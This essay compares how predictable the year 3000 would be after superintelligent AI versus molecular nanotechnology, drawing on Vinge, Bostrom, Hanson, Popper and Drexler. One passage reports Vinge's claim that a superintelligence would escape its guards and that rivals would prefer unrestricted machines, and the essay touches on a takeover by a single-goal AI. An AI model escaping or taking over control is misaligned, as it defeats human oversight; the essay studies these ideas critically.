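# How forecastable the long-run future is after transformative AI compared with other transformative technologies

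## What it means to forecast the far future across a technological transition

Long-range forecasting means using present evidence to predict what the world will be like centuries or millennia from now. This is harder if a new technology changes human life as deeply as farming or steam power did. Two candidates are artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly everything and manufacturing that assembles goods from individual atoms and molecules. How much anyone can know about the world after such a change may depend on which technology comes first.

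Suppose one world develops advanced manufacturing but not transformative AI. A machine the size of a kitchen oven turns cheap raw material into computers, medicines or weapons, and can copy itself. Goods become very cheap and wars very dangerous, but people still run governments, courts and companies. Another world develops transformative AI. The AI does research and strategy better than any person, and it may soon govern too, either because people hand over the work or because they can no longer refuse. In which world could someone alive today predict more about the year 3000?

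It seems natural that we could say more about a future run by people than about one shaped by superhuman AI, since we know a good deal about people. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge went further, arguing that superhuman intelligence would make the future unknowable. Others reply that a capable enough agent gets what it aims at, so its goals may be a better guide to the year 3000 than a thousand years of human politics. The disagreement is partly about the world and partly about the phrase "say more", which can mean several different things.

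### The technologies

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and described systems that would probably qualify. One is AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology, which then drives the transition. Another is AI that can do, at similar cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016. Surveillance tools or autonomous weapons would also count if they became powerful enough. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that most readers have set the bar too low. To show how high it is, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these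 measures, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than any change after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Superintelligence is a narrower idea. It means a system, or a collection of systems, that far exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) includes general wisdom and social skills among those fields, and allows the system to run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do jobs that no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. Without that exclusion, a large modern state could already count as a superintelligence, and the contrast between the two worlds would disappear. A superintelligence would very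 probably be transformative, but transformative AI need not be superintelligent. On Karnofsky's account, AI that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while people went on making all the decisions.

Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), is general-purpose manufacturing that places atoms and molecules precisely and cheaply. The word "nanotechnology" also covers carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, but Open Philanthropy noted in a review that these do not amount to programmable manufacturing of large objects. Drexler later calculated that a factory version would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and that production equipment would double its own stock in the same time.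 Ten doublings would turn one factory into about a thousand in a little over a day.

Nobody has built anything of the kind, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can. Laboratory work is still at a very small scale. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) worked at four degrees above absolute zero and used upright molecules to transfer carbon atoms, two at a time, to chosen sites on a silicon surface. The steps they measured succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. Their largest pattern held 18 carbon atoms, while a kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10^25. AI is much further along. In late 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though no public system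 yet exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

The two worlds overlap more than the opening example suggested. An AI that invented molecular nanotechnology would satisfy Karnofsky's definition, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists nanotechnology among the dangers of a period in which AI compresses a century of technical progress into a decade. So the important difference between the worlds is less which technology people build than who decides what happens afterwards. Saying that institutions stay recognisable means that human voters, firms, states and courts still make the decisions.

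Institutions could stay recognisable through a great deal of upheaval. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine every development from 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Cabinets and courts would still exist, but people would not think or confer ten times faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect worse decisions. A forecaster who knows that institutions will stay recognisable knows who will be acting and roughly by what rules, but may still have little idea what they will do.

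### Timing, route, destination and conditional forecasts

The future is forecastable if evidence available now justifies giving some outcomes clearly higher probability than others. This definition leaves open what sort of outcomes we are trying to forecast.

One kind of uncertainty is about when a technology will arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but he did not think anyone could forecast this with high certainty. Experts also disagreed about nanotechnology. Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given money and agreement on how to proceed, while most of the other scientists it consulted thought the technology was further off. Bostrom had earlier given a general reason why timing is hard to predict: studying what physics permits can show, at most, what will happen if people want it to happen, but not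 when. This uncertainty matters less than one might expect for forecasts of the year 3000, since 2035 and 2085 are both more than nine centuries earlier. The arrival date matters mainly because different people would be in charge.

A forecast can be about the route, meaning the sequence of events during and after the transition, such as which country gets there first, which treaties hold, and whether a war breaks out. It can also be about the destination, the lasting state the world ends up in, if there is one. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) offers a way to say something about the destination while knowing very little about the route. Its Technological Completion Conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, it will eventually yield every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding decisions and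 accidents affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do. Researchers can identify some of these capabilities today through what Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses calculation and simulation to study physical systems that nobody can yet build.

Bostrom himself pointed out that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be consistent with physics yet too difficult to reach however long the effort lasts, or nobody may ever get round to developing it. The conjecture's condition might also fail, if civilisation collapses or gives up science. A more serious limit for present purposes seems to be that even a complete list of capabilities would not show what people do with them, and a world that can make almost anything might be free or might be a tyranny. Bostrom granted that the uses depend on laws, choices, the order in which capabilities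 arrive, and chance. The conjecture therefore supports some foresight about the year 3000 in both worlds, but it helps least with the matters people care about most.

Conditional forecasts have the form "if someone does this, that will follow". An engineer may not know whether anyone will ever breach a certain dam but still know exactly which villages would flood if someone did. Planners need conditional forecasts most, because they have to compare the consequences of different actions. A forecast of where humanity will end up can be completely accurate and still not help them choose. For example, someone who knew for certain that humanity would die out before the year 3000, whatever anyone did, would know the most important fact about the far future but could do nothing with it.

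Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, discussing the social effects of nanotechnology, argued that preparation takes a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions, and that predictability is irrelevant. Bostrom replied that each of these already involves a forecast. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and building a resilient institution requires a view about which institutions will prove resilient. Bostrom seems right that planners cannot avoid conditional forecasts, but his reply does not settle whether they can make good ones over a thousand years.

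### Degrees of predictability

Foresight of any of these sorts comes in degrees, and Bostrom counts very little as enough to have some. A person has some if they can rule out a single scenario, or if they merely have grounds for thinking one outcome likelier than another or for criticising somebody else's probabilities as less reasonable. By this standard, the claim that the future after superintelligence is wholly unknowable is extremely strong, since one well-founded exclusion refutes it. But a forecast can meet the standard without helping anyone make a decision. For example, if nothing travels faster than light, no probe launched from now on will be more than a thousand light years away by the year 3000, with or without superintelligence.

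Bostrom also denied that predictability must decline with distance in time. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be one hour after she sets out but easy to say where she will be after five, because by then she will have reached her destination. This example works only because the traveller has a destination, can reach it, and stays there. If a walker instead tosses a coin before each step to decide between left and right, her position becomes harder to predict the longer she walks. Her typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 10 paces after 100 steps and about 100 paces after 10,000. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a paper on whether our effects on the very distant future are too unpredictable to guide us, Tarsney (2023) mentions this kind of random walk as one way a society's moral values might drift.

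After a given transition, the world could resemble either one, or it could resemble the traveller in its technology and the coin-tosser in its politics. Bostrom's example of a predictable remote future is cosmology, where physics determines a good deal about the fate of the stars. That example is reasonable for the very long run, but it is little help for the year 3000, because the Sun will shine much as it does now regardless of who governs.

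### How long a state of affairs lasts

A traveller who has arrived may leave again, so the value of knowing a destination depends on how long the world stays there. Suppose that some state of affairs, such as a constitution or a ruling dynasty, has the same chance r of ending in every year. It gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through t years with probability (1 − r)^t. When r is small, this is very nearly

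e^(−rt)

where e is the constant 2.718... and the average lifetime is 1/r years. At r = 1% the chance of survival is 37% after a century and about 0.005% after a thousand years. At r = one in ten million it is still 90% after a million years.

The formula also converts a risk per century into a risk per year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years, which Tarsney converts into a constant yearly risk of about 0.69%. At that rate, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about one in a thousand.

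The lifetimes of real states fit the formula fairly well. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, examined 168 empires and found an average lifetime of 298 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.34%. At that rate the median lifetime should be about 207 years, and the actual median was 210. A statistical test found no significant departure from the formula, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the formula is true. Statisticians call a process with constant risk memoryless, because an empire that has stood for five centuries is as likely to end in the next year as one founded last month.

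In a sample of 168 empires, the formula predicts that only about 0.2 would last around 2,000 years, but the Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in Iran each lasted that long. Much also depends on what counts as the same empire, since the data treat Rome and Byzantium as a single state and every Chinese dynasty as a new one. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) found that among premodern societies, the risk of a state's ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. A constant r is therefore probably wrong for a young state, but it is a fair approximation for the later centuries, which make up most of the time between now and the year 3000.

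At Ciliberti's rate, a state that exists today has about a 4% chance of still existing in the year 3000. Someone in the world of cheap manufacturing and human government can therefore forecast with some confidence that any particular state will be gone, but can't use the formula to predict what will have replaced it. Voters and courts of some kind may exist then even if every present example is gone, so recognisable institutions help less with forecasting than they first appear to.

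For a state of affairs to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, r must be no more than about one in 9,500, some thirty times lower than the rate for empires. The question of lock-in is whether AI could reduce r that much. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The possibility of lock-in can dominate a forecaster's estimate even if she thinks it unlikely. Suppose she gives a 10% probability to r being one in ten million and a 90% probability to its being 1%. Her probability that the state lasts a thousand years is then about 10%, almost all of it from the case she thought unlikely. If she instead applied the formula to the probability-weighted average of the two rates, she would get about 0.012%, some 800 times too small.

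## Why superintelligence is said to make the future unknowable

Estimating how long a state of affairs will last requires some idea of what that state might be. Vinge argued that no one alive today could have such an idea if the transition produced superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, meaning a point at which change becomes so fast or strange that earlier expectations fail. He thought science fiction writers had felt this effect first. When they tried to work out carefully what technology would do, they met "an opaque wall across the future", which now stood decades away instead of millions of years.

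### Vinge's argument

Vinge did not set his argument out in premises, but it seems to need these:

1. To forecast what a society will do, we have to model the agents who make its decisions.
2. We cannot model agents much more intelligent than we are.
3. Once superintelligence exists, agents much more intelligent than we are will make the decisions.
4. Therefore, we cannot forecast what society will do once superintelligence exists.

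The first premise describes how people ordinarily forecast one another. Someone who expects a finance minister to delay a tax rise until after an election has, in effect, imagined being the minister. Vinge thought this ability to simulate hypothetical situations set people apart from other animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Machines would run such simulations much faster than brains can, and could use them to work out how to build better machines. The result would be rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, which the statistician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

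Vinge defended the second premise with an analogy in a *Wired* interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions left people in Twain's position, because people could understand the consequences even when they had not expected them. By this analogy, superintelligence would put us in the goldfish's position, unable to understand the consequences even if someone explained them.

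Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. Only strong superhumanity would make the future unknowable. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. By the same reasoning, a human mind running at high speed is still a human mind, and we could hope to understand what it wanted even if we could not keep up with it.

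The third premise also needs defending, because people might keep a superintelligence as a tool and go on making the decisions themselves. Drexler had argued that they could confine such machines and use the results safely. Vinge replied that even a weakly superhuman mind would get out. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have about 19,000 years to plan during one of their weeks. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. These are arguments about incentives, and treaties or good engineering might defeat them. They also fit poorly with the conclusion that the future is unknowable, because Vinge was confident that the machine would escape even though he did not say how.

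His attempt to describe strong superhumanity is probably the best support for his second premise. In his account, such minds would communicate far faster than speech, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. Much of what we know about societies assumes that people are separate and persist over time. If minds could merge and divide, it would be hard to say who had voted, who owed a debt or who should go to prison.

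Vinge's conclusion varied in strength, so an objection that refutes the strong version may not affect the mild one. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), he called things after the singularity "completely unknowable". Replying to critics in 1998, he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it, but in the slides for a later talk (Vinge, 2005) he described it as only less knowable. In a 2008 conversation that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the singularity.

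### Expectations that rest on evolution, physics and game theory

Vinge's premises concern the minds that will be in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young theorist of AI, argued in 1998 that much of our other knowledge would fail too. He made the argument in an online symposium on Vinge's idea, organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list.

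Yudkowsky complained that when people imagine a changed future, they alter one thing and carry over the rest from habit. These habits summarise regularities that people have observed, which he traced to three sources, none of which he expected to survive: evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and game theory (the theory of how agents act when their results depend on one another's choices) as it works among mortals.

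Parents love their children, for example, because evolution favoured parents who did, but a superintelligence could redesign any creature and override what evolution had left. Yudkowsky considered the familiar behaviour of solid objects a waste of matter. A basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny components to trace a curve that a short calculation would give, so a superintelligence could instead turn the ball into a computer and simulate the throw. As for game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one agent.

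He also proposed that anyone who makes an argument about life after superintelligence should be able to program it into a blank AI, which has no human background to fill the gaps. The claim that anything travelling to another star must first leave the Earth passes this test, but the claim that people will always want jobs because work gives life meaning immediately fails.

But Yudkowsky showed less than he claimed. Replacing basketballs with simulated ones would not change the underlying physics, since the computers have to obey it. Selection works on anything that copies itself with variations, including software. Yudkowsky also asked about game theory, which may apply better to several superintelligences competing for limited energy than to people, who often miscalculate their own interests. If only one agent remains, game theory no longer applies, but nearly everything then depends on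 what that agent wants, and Yudkowsky himself later held that we can sometimes predict the outcomes of a smarter mind's actions without predicting its moves. His argument is strongest against forecasts that rely on human nature.

### Discoveries that nobody can foresee

If the philosopher Karl Popper was right, part of the future is unpredictable even without superintelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, above all Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. In the preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* discusses, he claimed to refute them on purely logical grounds. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history. In support of the second premise, he argued that anyone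 who could say today what scientists will first learn tomorrow would already have learned it. He thought that no predictor, including a calculating machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but it does not follow that people will ever acquire any. Rough foresight is also possible, since people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. And ignorance of some important developments does not rule out knowledge of others. These objections seem right. They leave Popper with only an inductive argument that unexpected discoveries will probably change the world again because they often have before.

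Popper's argument applies however fast knowledge grows, because a discovery can't be known in advance whether it comes next week or next century. But faster growth puts more discoveries between a forecaster and a given date. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that AI packs a century of progress into a decade. If that decade falls before 2050 and progress then returns to its old pace, forecasting 2050 becomes about as hard as forecasting 2140 would be without AI. A forecast for the year 3000 already spans nearly a thousand years of discovery, so ninety more make little difference, and Popper's argument applies with or without AI.

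Acceleration matters more to a long-range forecaster if it continues. But if it continues long enough, it may lead to technological maturity, the hypothetical state in which nearly every important capability that can be invented has been invented. We still could not say today what all the discoveries would be, but we could expect new ones to stop causing upheaval after that point.

Hanson came to think that he and Vinge disagreed mainly about speed. In *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a post to the mailing list, he said most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of further effort could produce minds and societies we cannot now picture. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson doubted it because economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had recently become much faster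 without much effect on growth. Hal Finney (1998) answered that computers might still account for too little of the world's thinking to affect growth. Hanson replied that even an economy growing as fast as total computing power might take two years to double, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's prediction.

Finney's answer looks more plausible now that AI proves theorems and completes software tasks that would take a person a day. But even the slower transition Hanson envisioned could end centuries before the year 3000, so knowing who was right about the speed doesn't help much in judging how predictable that year is.

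### Fast change does not entail unpredictability

Bostrom complained in the symposium that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims. He called them Verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far better than ours come to exist), and Unpredictability (we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Using one word for them makes it easy to assume that the third follows from the first two.

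Verticality and Superintelligence do not entail Unpredictability, as one possible case shows. Bostrom mentioned a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If somebody built it tomorrow and it took over within a week, progress would be extremely fast and the machine extremely intelligent, yet we could forecast the distant future better than we can forecast the next election, because we would know that it contained a great many park benches. An actual superintelligence might be nothing like this, and Bostrom himself found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that was. Unpredictability also does not require superintelligence, since share prices are already hard to forecast.

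The third claim is that nobody could even come to know much about the later world. Bostrom added that, if this were true, there would be no reason to try to steer the transition. He made some predictions himself, for instance that a superintelligence would spread outwards through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He granted that even someone who knew its goals might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would serve them best, or to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. But people can predict things they cannot experience, as when someone born deaf predicts which concerts will sell out.

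Vinge contrasts Mark Twain, who could have understood the world of 2012 after a day or two of explanation, with a goldfish, which could not. But Twain could not have forecast that world in 1880. Vinge's analogy is about whether someone could understand the future once it was explained, whereas forecasting has to be done beforehand, without an explanation. Being like Twain therefore gives us less foresight than the contrast suggests, and being like the goldfish might limit our foresight less.

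### Whether superintelligence would leave us as goldfish

Hanson objected to the analogy itself, which treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought the sciences of the mind supported a sharp division between systems that can express almost any claim and systems that have only a few built-in skills. He placed humans in the first group because they have language. Goldfish do not understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, whereas humans are capable of it. Groups of people also already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared humans and a superintelligence to two computers with different amounts of memory, and thought there was no evidence for a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch.

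Generality guarantees less than this suggests, because being able to follow any one step of a calculation doesn't mean a person can follow a trillion of them. At one step a second, that would take nearly 32,000 years. If a superintelligence's reasoning were that long, we couldn't follow all of it even if we could understand each step. But Hanson needed only the weaker claim that we can grasp the general nature of such a mind, much as an economist can explain why a price rose without knowing why each customer bought. He saw no sharp limit to how far ahead we can see, only the usual "fog of possibilities", perhaps somewhat thicker than before.

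Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition, but found a less extreme possibility increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much greater than a person's but draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". In the *Wired* interview, Vinge also allowed that the new world would make sense to people who had raised their own intelligence as it developed. The limit on prediction therefore applies to people without such enhancement, including those who have to make plans today.

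Finney tried to show that we could predict some things about a superintelligence even if we understood it no better than insects understand people. Butterflies avoid us as they avoid other large animals, which is often the right thing to do, and lice and cockroaches have done very well living with us. But insects acquired these instincts by selection over a great many generations, in which the ones that reacted wrongly tended to die, and even so, no instinct prepared lice for insecticide. We would have to get our expectations right before meeting a superintelligence.

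Hanson's practical worry was that the word "unknowable" had stopped clever people from thinking past a certain date. Brand (1999) similarly observed in *The Singularity* that people had begun to treat events a few decades away as unknowable and to see haste as a virtue. These effects are a good reason to use the word carefully, but they don't show whether Vinge was right.

### Limits that bind any mind

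Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable and, like Bostrom, thought that we have some foresight if we can tell that some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, the evidence made it very likely, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Forecasts about a world dominated by AI may be much less reliable than that and still give us some foresight.

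Nielsen thought we could start by ruling out some technologies. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. If quantum mechanics is right, a superintelligence cannot build such a device either. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be, and theories we already have may imply more such limits.

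He doubted that limits of this kind reveal much about politics or economics, but a few do. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if two people encrypt a message with a random secret key that is as long as the message and used only once, an eavesdropper who intercepts it learns nothing about its contents, however intelligent the eavesdropper is. Private communication should therefore remain possible in principle after superintelligence, although a superintelligence might still obtain the key by other means, such as bribing the person who holds it.

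Nobody has proved the other supposed limits, but they are easy to confuse with the proven ones. One of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians had proved that no deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) solves every case efficiently. Nielsen said that the proof also covered quantum computers, but at the time nobody had ruled out an efficient algorithm even for ordinary computers that make random choices.

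The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much the difference matters. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions that each mention three of the choices. There are 2^n possible combinations of n choices, so each extra choice doubles the number to try. Under the hypothesis, better methods could slow this growth, but none could make it less than exponential. Researchers relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its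 own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after one of its internal models found the core algorithm without human input.

A forecaster who in 2025 had listed this as something no superintelligence could do would have been wrong the following year. The refutation does not affect the proved limit on Succinct Circuit Value, and a method that avoids exponential growth can still be far too slow to use. But it suggests that the list should exclude conjectures, even those many experts rely on. It also bears on the dispute between Hanson and Vinge, because researchers understood the refutation well enough to simplify it within days, though many earlier results had assumed that the hypothesis was true. They were in Mark Twain's position, since they could understand the discovery once it had been made, but that ability had not helped them foresee it.

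### The part of the claim that survives

Vinge's first two premises look plausible together partly because "model" can mean either reproducing an agent's reasoning or predicting some features of what the agent does. If it means reproducing reasoning, the second premise is surely true, because anyone who could reproduce the reasoning of a much more intelligent mind would be as intelligent as it is. But the first premise is then false, because people forecast without reproducing anyone's reasoning when they rely on physics, or on the fact that rivals for a scarce thing will bid up its price. If "model" means only predicting some features, the first premise is more plausible, but neither Vinge's goldfish comparison nor anything else in his argument establishes the second. The strong claim that the world after superintelligence is completely unknowable therefore fails.

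The weaker claim, that we would understand a world with superintelligence less well than we have understood earlier changes, seems to hold. Much of our ability to predict particular decisions comes from putting ourselves in another person's place, which works because we share their needs, fears and limits. This would help little with minds that merge and divide, or whose reasons are too long for us to follow. Forecasts of intermediate events, such as who will ally with whom or what will replace courts and elections, would lose the most reliability, while those based on physics or proved mathematics would lose hardly any. Whether we can forecast the eventual outcome depends a good deal on whether we can find out what superintelligent agents want, and Vinge gave no general reason to think we can't.

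How much predictive ability we would lose depends on how well we can now predict people by imagining ourselves in their place. This works fairly well for a finance minister next spring but badly for whoever governs in the year 3000, even if that person is as human as we are.

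## Why a transition led by nanotechnology is thought easier to foresee, and for how long

Some writers think a world led by molecular nanotechnology would be easier to foresee than one led by superintelligence. We can predict decisions by imagining ourselves in the decision-makers' place only while those decision-makers are human, and they still would be if nanotechnology arrived without superintelligence. These writers also argue that engineers can work out much of what the new machines could do from known physics. We could then calculate the capabilities first and use ordinary social science to predict how people would respond.

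### Designing machines that nobody can build yet

Drexler's method, which he calls theoretical applied science or exploratory engineering, allows only designs that rest on well-tested physical laws. In his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*, he applied it to bearings, motors, computers and whole factories, and defended it in an appendix.

Engineers normally test a design by building it. Drexler could not build his, so he needed rules for rejecting bad designs. Phoenix quotes two of them in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. One rules out any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics, such as an engine that runs only on the warmth of the air around it. The other rules out any device that needs a material stronger than any that scientists know of or can describe with accepted models. This rule is stricter than physics requires, because stronger materials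 may exist. An engineer who follows it will miss some possible machines but is less likely to accept an impossible one.

The results are therefore lower bounds on performance. In 1850 someone could have shown, by describing a suitable steamship, that a traveller could cross the Atlantic in two weeks. The later invention of the aeroplane would not have proved them wrong.

Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, wrote that the method excludes wormholes, for example, because the physics is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts because they would require a scientific discovery. He thought Drexler's machines needed only engineering. If he was right, the method avoids Popper's problem about future knowledge, because an engineer who relies on existing science does not have to foresee a discovery.

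Drexler's design for a mechanical computer shows how far such calculations can go. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, considers it perhaps the best characterised design for a mechanical computer on this scale, though nobody has built it. Its working parts are knobbed rods about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide that slide inside a solid housing. Where two rods cross at right angles, the position of one determines whether the other can move.

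Suppose two rods cross a third, and each blocks the third when slid in. The third rod can move only when both of the others are out. Engineers call this a NOR gate. Enough NOR gates can compute any logical function, so a whole computer could in principle be built from sliding rods.

Drexler's benchmark version has a million of these blocking points and 10,000 registers, which store the data. It fits in a cube about 400 nanometres across, roughly a two-hundredth of the width of a human hair. According to Freitas, it would perform about a billion operations a second, ten times as many as a typical desktop computer in 1998, and use about 60 billionths of a watt.

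Readers can use thermodynamics to partly check the last figure. Resetting a register turns about kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If the computer resets all 10,000 registers a billion times a second, the resets alone produce about 30 billionths of a watt of heat, half of Drexler's total.

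The computer would be slow for its size. Signals travel along the rods at about the speed of sound, while electrical signals can approach the speed of light, so Freitas thinks electronic devices on the same scale might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But he also notes that mechanical designs are easier to understand and model. That makes them more useful for setting a reliable lower bound, even though they are slower.

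A design can be sound even if no one can assemble it. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council, which advises the US government, explained that simple assembly processes fail for complicated objects because if each step works with probability p, then n steps in a row all work with probability p^n. The best success rate that Cowie and colleagues measured when placing carbon on silicon was 97%. At that rate, a thousand consecutive steps would all succeed about six times in a hundred trillion attempts. Factories and living cells get round this problem by sorting parts and correcting errors, but a machine that built large objects from molecules would have to do this extremely well, at very high speed and with little wasted energy.

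The Council found that Drexler and others had given technical arguments that engineers could eventually do this, but it also saw a large gap between laboratory results and the cheap manufacture of computers or buildings. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, noted in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* that the Council called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis" and recommended experiments. Drexler has since described the report as an endorsement of his physical principles. Both descriptions can be right, because a machine may break no physical law and still fail too often to be useful. It may also work only if it is built larger and run more slowly, and then it might be no better than existing technology.

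The method also does not give dates. The Council calculated that if chip makers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046, but it cautioned that the actual course would depend on many factors nobody can predict. The chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* likewise distinguishes results, some of which we can foresee, from the path and timetable, which we can't. Drexler's own dated forecasts did badly, and a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* points out that he came last of seven futurists in a review of predictions from 1995.

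Dates matter little for forecasts of the year 3000, though. In Edge's *Drexler's Law*, Drexler proposed that physical technology evolves toward the limits set by physical law, and that a technology close to those limits must build with atomic precision. If he is right, someone in 1992 could describe part of the equipment available to people a thousand years later. But the law, like Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, covers only the equipment, so a forecaster would still need to predict what people would do with it.

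### Hanson's five scenarios

In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, an abstract he posted before a US government workshop, Hanson (2003) proposed translating engineers' descriptions into economic terms so that economists could apply their existing models. The resulting paper sets out five assumptions, from conservative to radical, and each scenario adds the next assumption.

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson did not take sides on whether the radical versions are feasible. He considered them less likely than the mild ones, but economists already understood the mild ones fairly well, and the radical ones would change society more. The radical scenarios are less likely partly because each scenario on his list adds an assumption to the previous ones. If each assumption had an even chance of holding once the previous ones did, all five would hold about 3% of the time.

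He begins with atomic precision, meaning only that manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might give us smaller and cheaper computers, better sensors and tiny medical implants. Its other uses would depend on which atoms manufacturers could place, in what surroundings, and at what cost. Firms, prices and trade would work much as they do now.

He then supposes that general-purpose plants replace most specialised factories. Something similar happened in computing. Chips designed for a single task were faster and used less energy, but general-purpose chips became cheap because manufacturers made so many of them, and programming one was easier than designing a new device. If general-purpose plants replaced specialised factories for the same reasons, they would need fewer kinds of raw material, and firms could switch products cheaply. Consumers would have more variety, models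 would change faster, and workers' skills would be less tied to one product. Where transport was expensive, customers would get their goods from the nearest suitable plant.

Under local production, small plants in or near people's homes would do most manufacturing. Machines would have to do nearly all the work, including finding and repairing their own faults. Most of the cost of transport and manufacturing labour would disappear, but energy, materials, waste disposal, plant rental, design, marketing and regulation would still cost money. Countries that depend on assembling goods for export would presumably lose most of that trade. Hobbyists could design products, and people would copy other designers' work illegally, as they do with software. Hanson expected any company that owned the technical standards for the plants to hold a commanding position in the economy, as Intel and Microsoft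 did with personal computers.

The next assumption, over-capacity, is that plants are so fast and cheap that they stand idle most of the time, as home computers do. Using a plant for another hour then costs almost nothing, and the fixed costs of design, marketing and regulation dominate. Suppose that designing a chair costs $1 million and making one costs $2 in materials and energy. A designer with 10,000 customers has to charge $102 per chair to break even, but one with a million customers has to charge only $3. Popular goods would be very cheap and unusual ones expensive, even if they contained the same materials.

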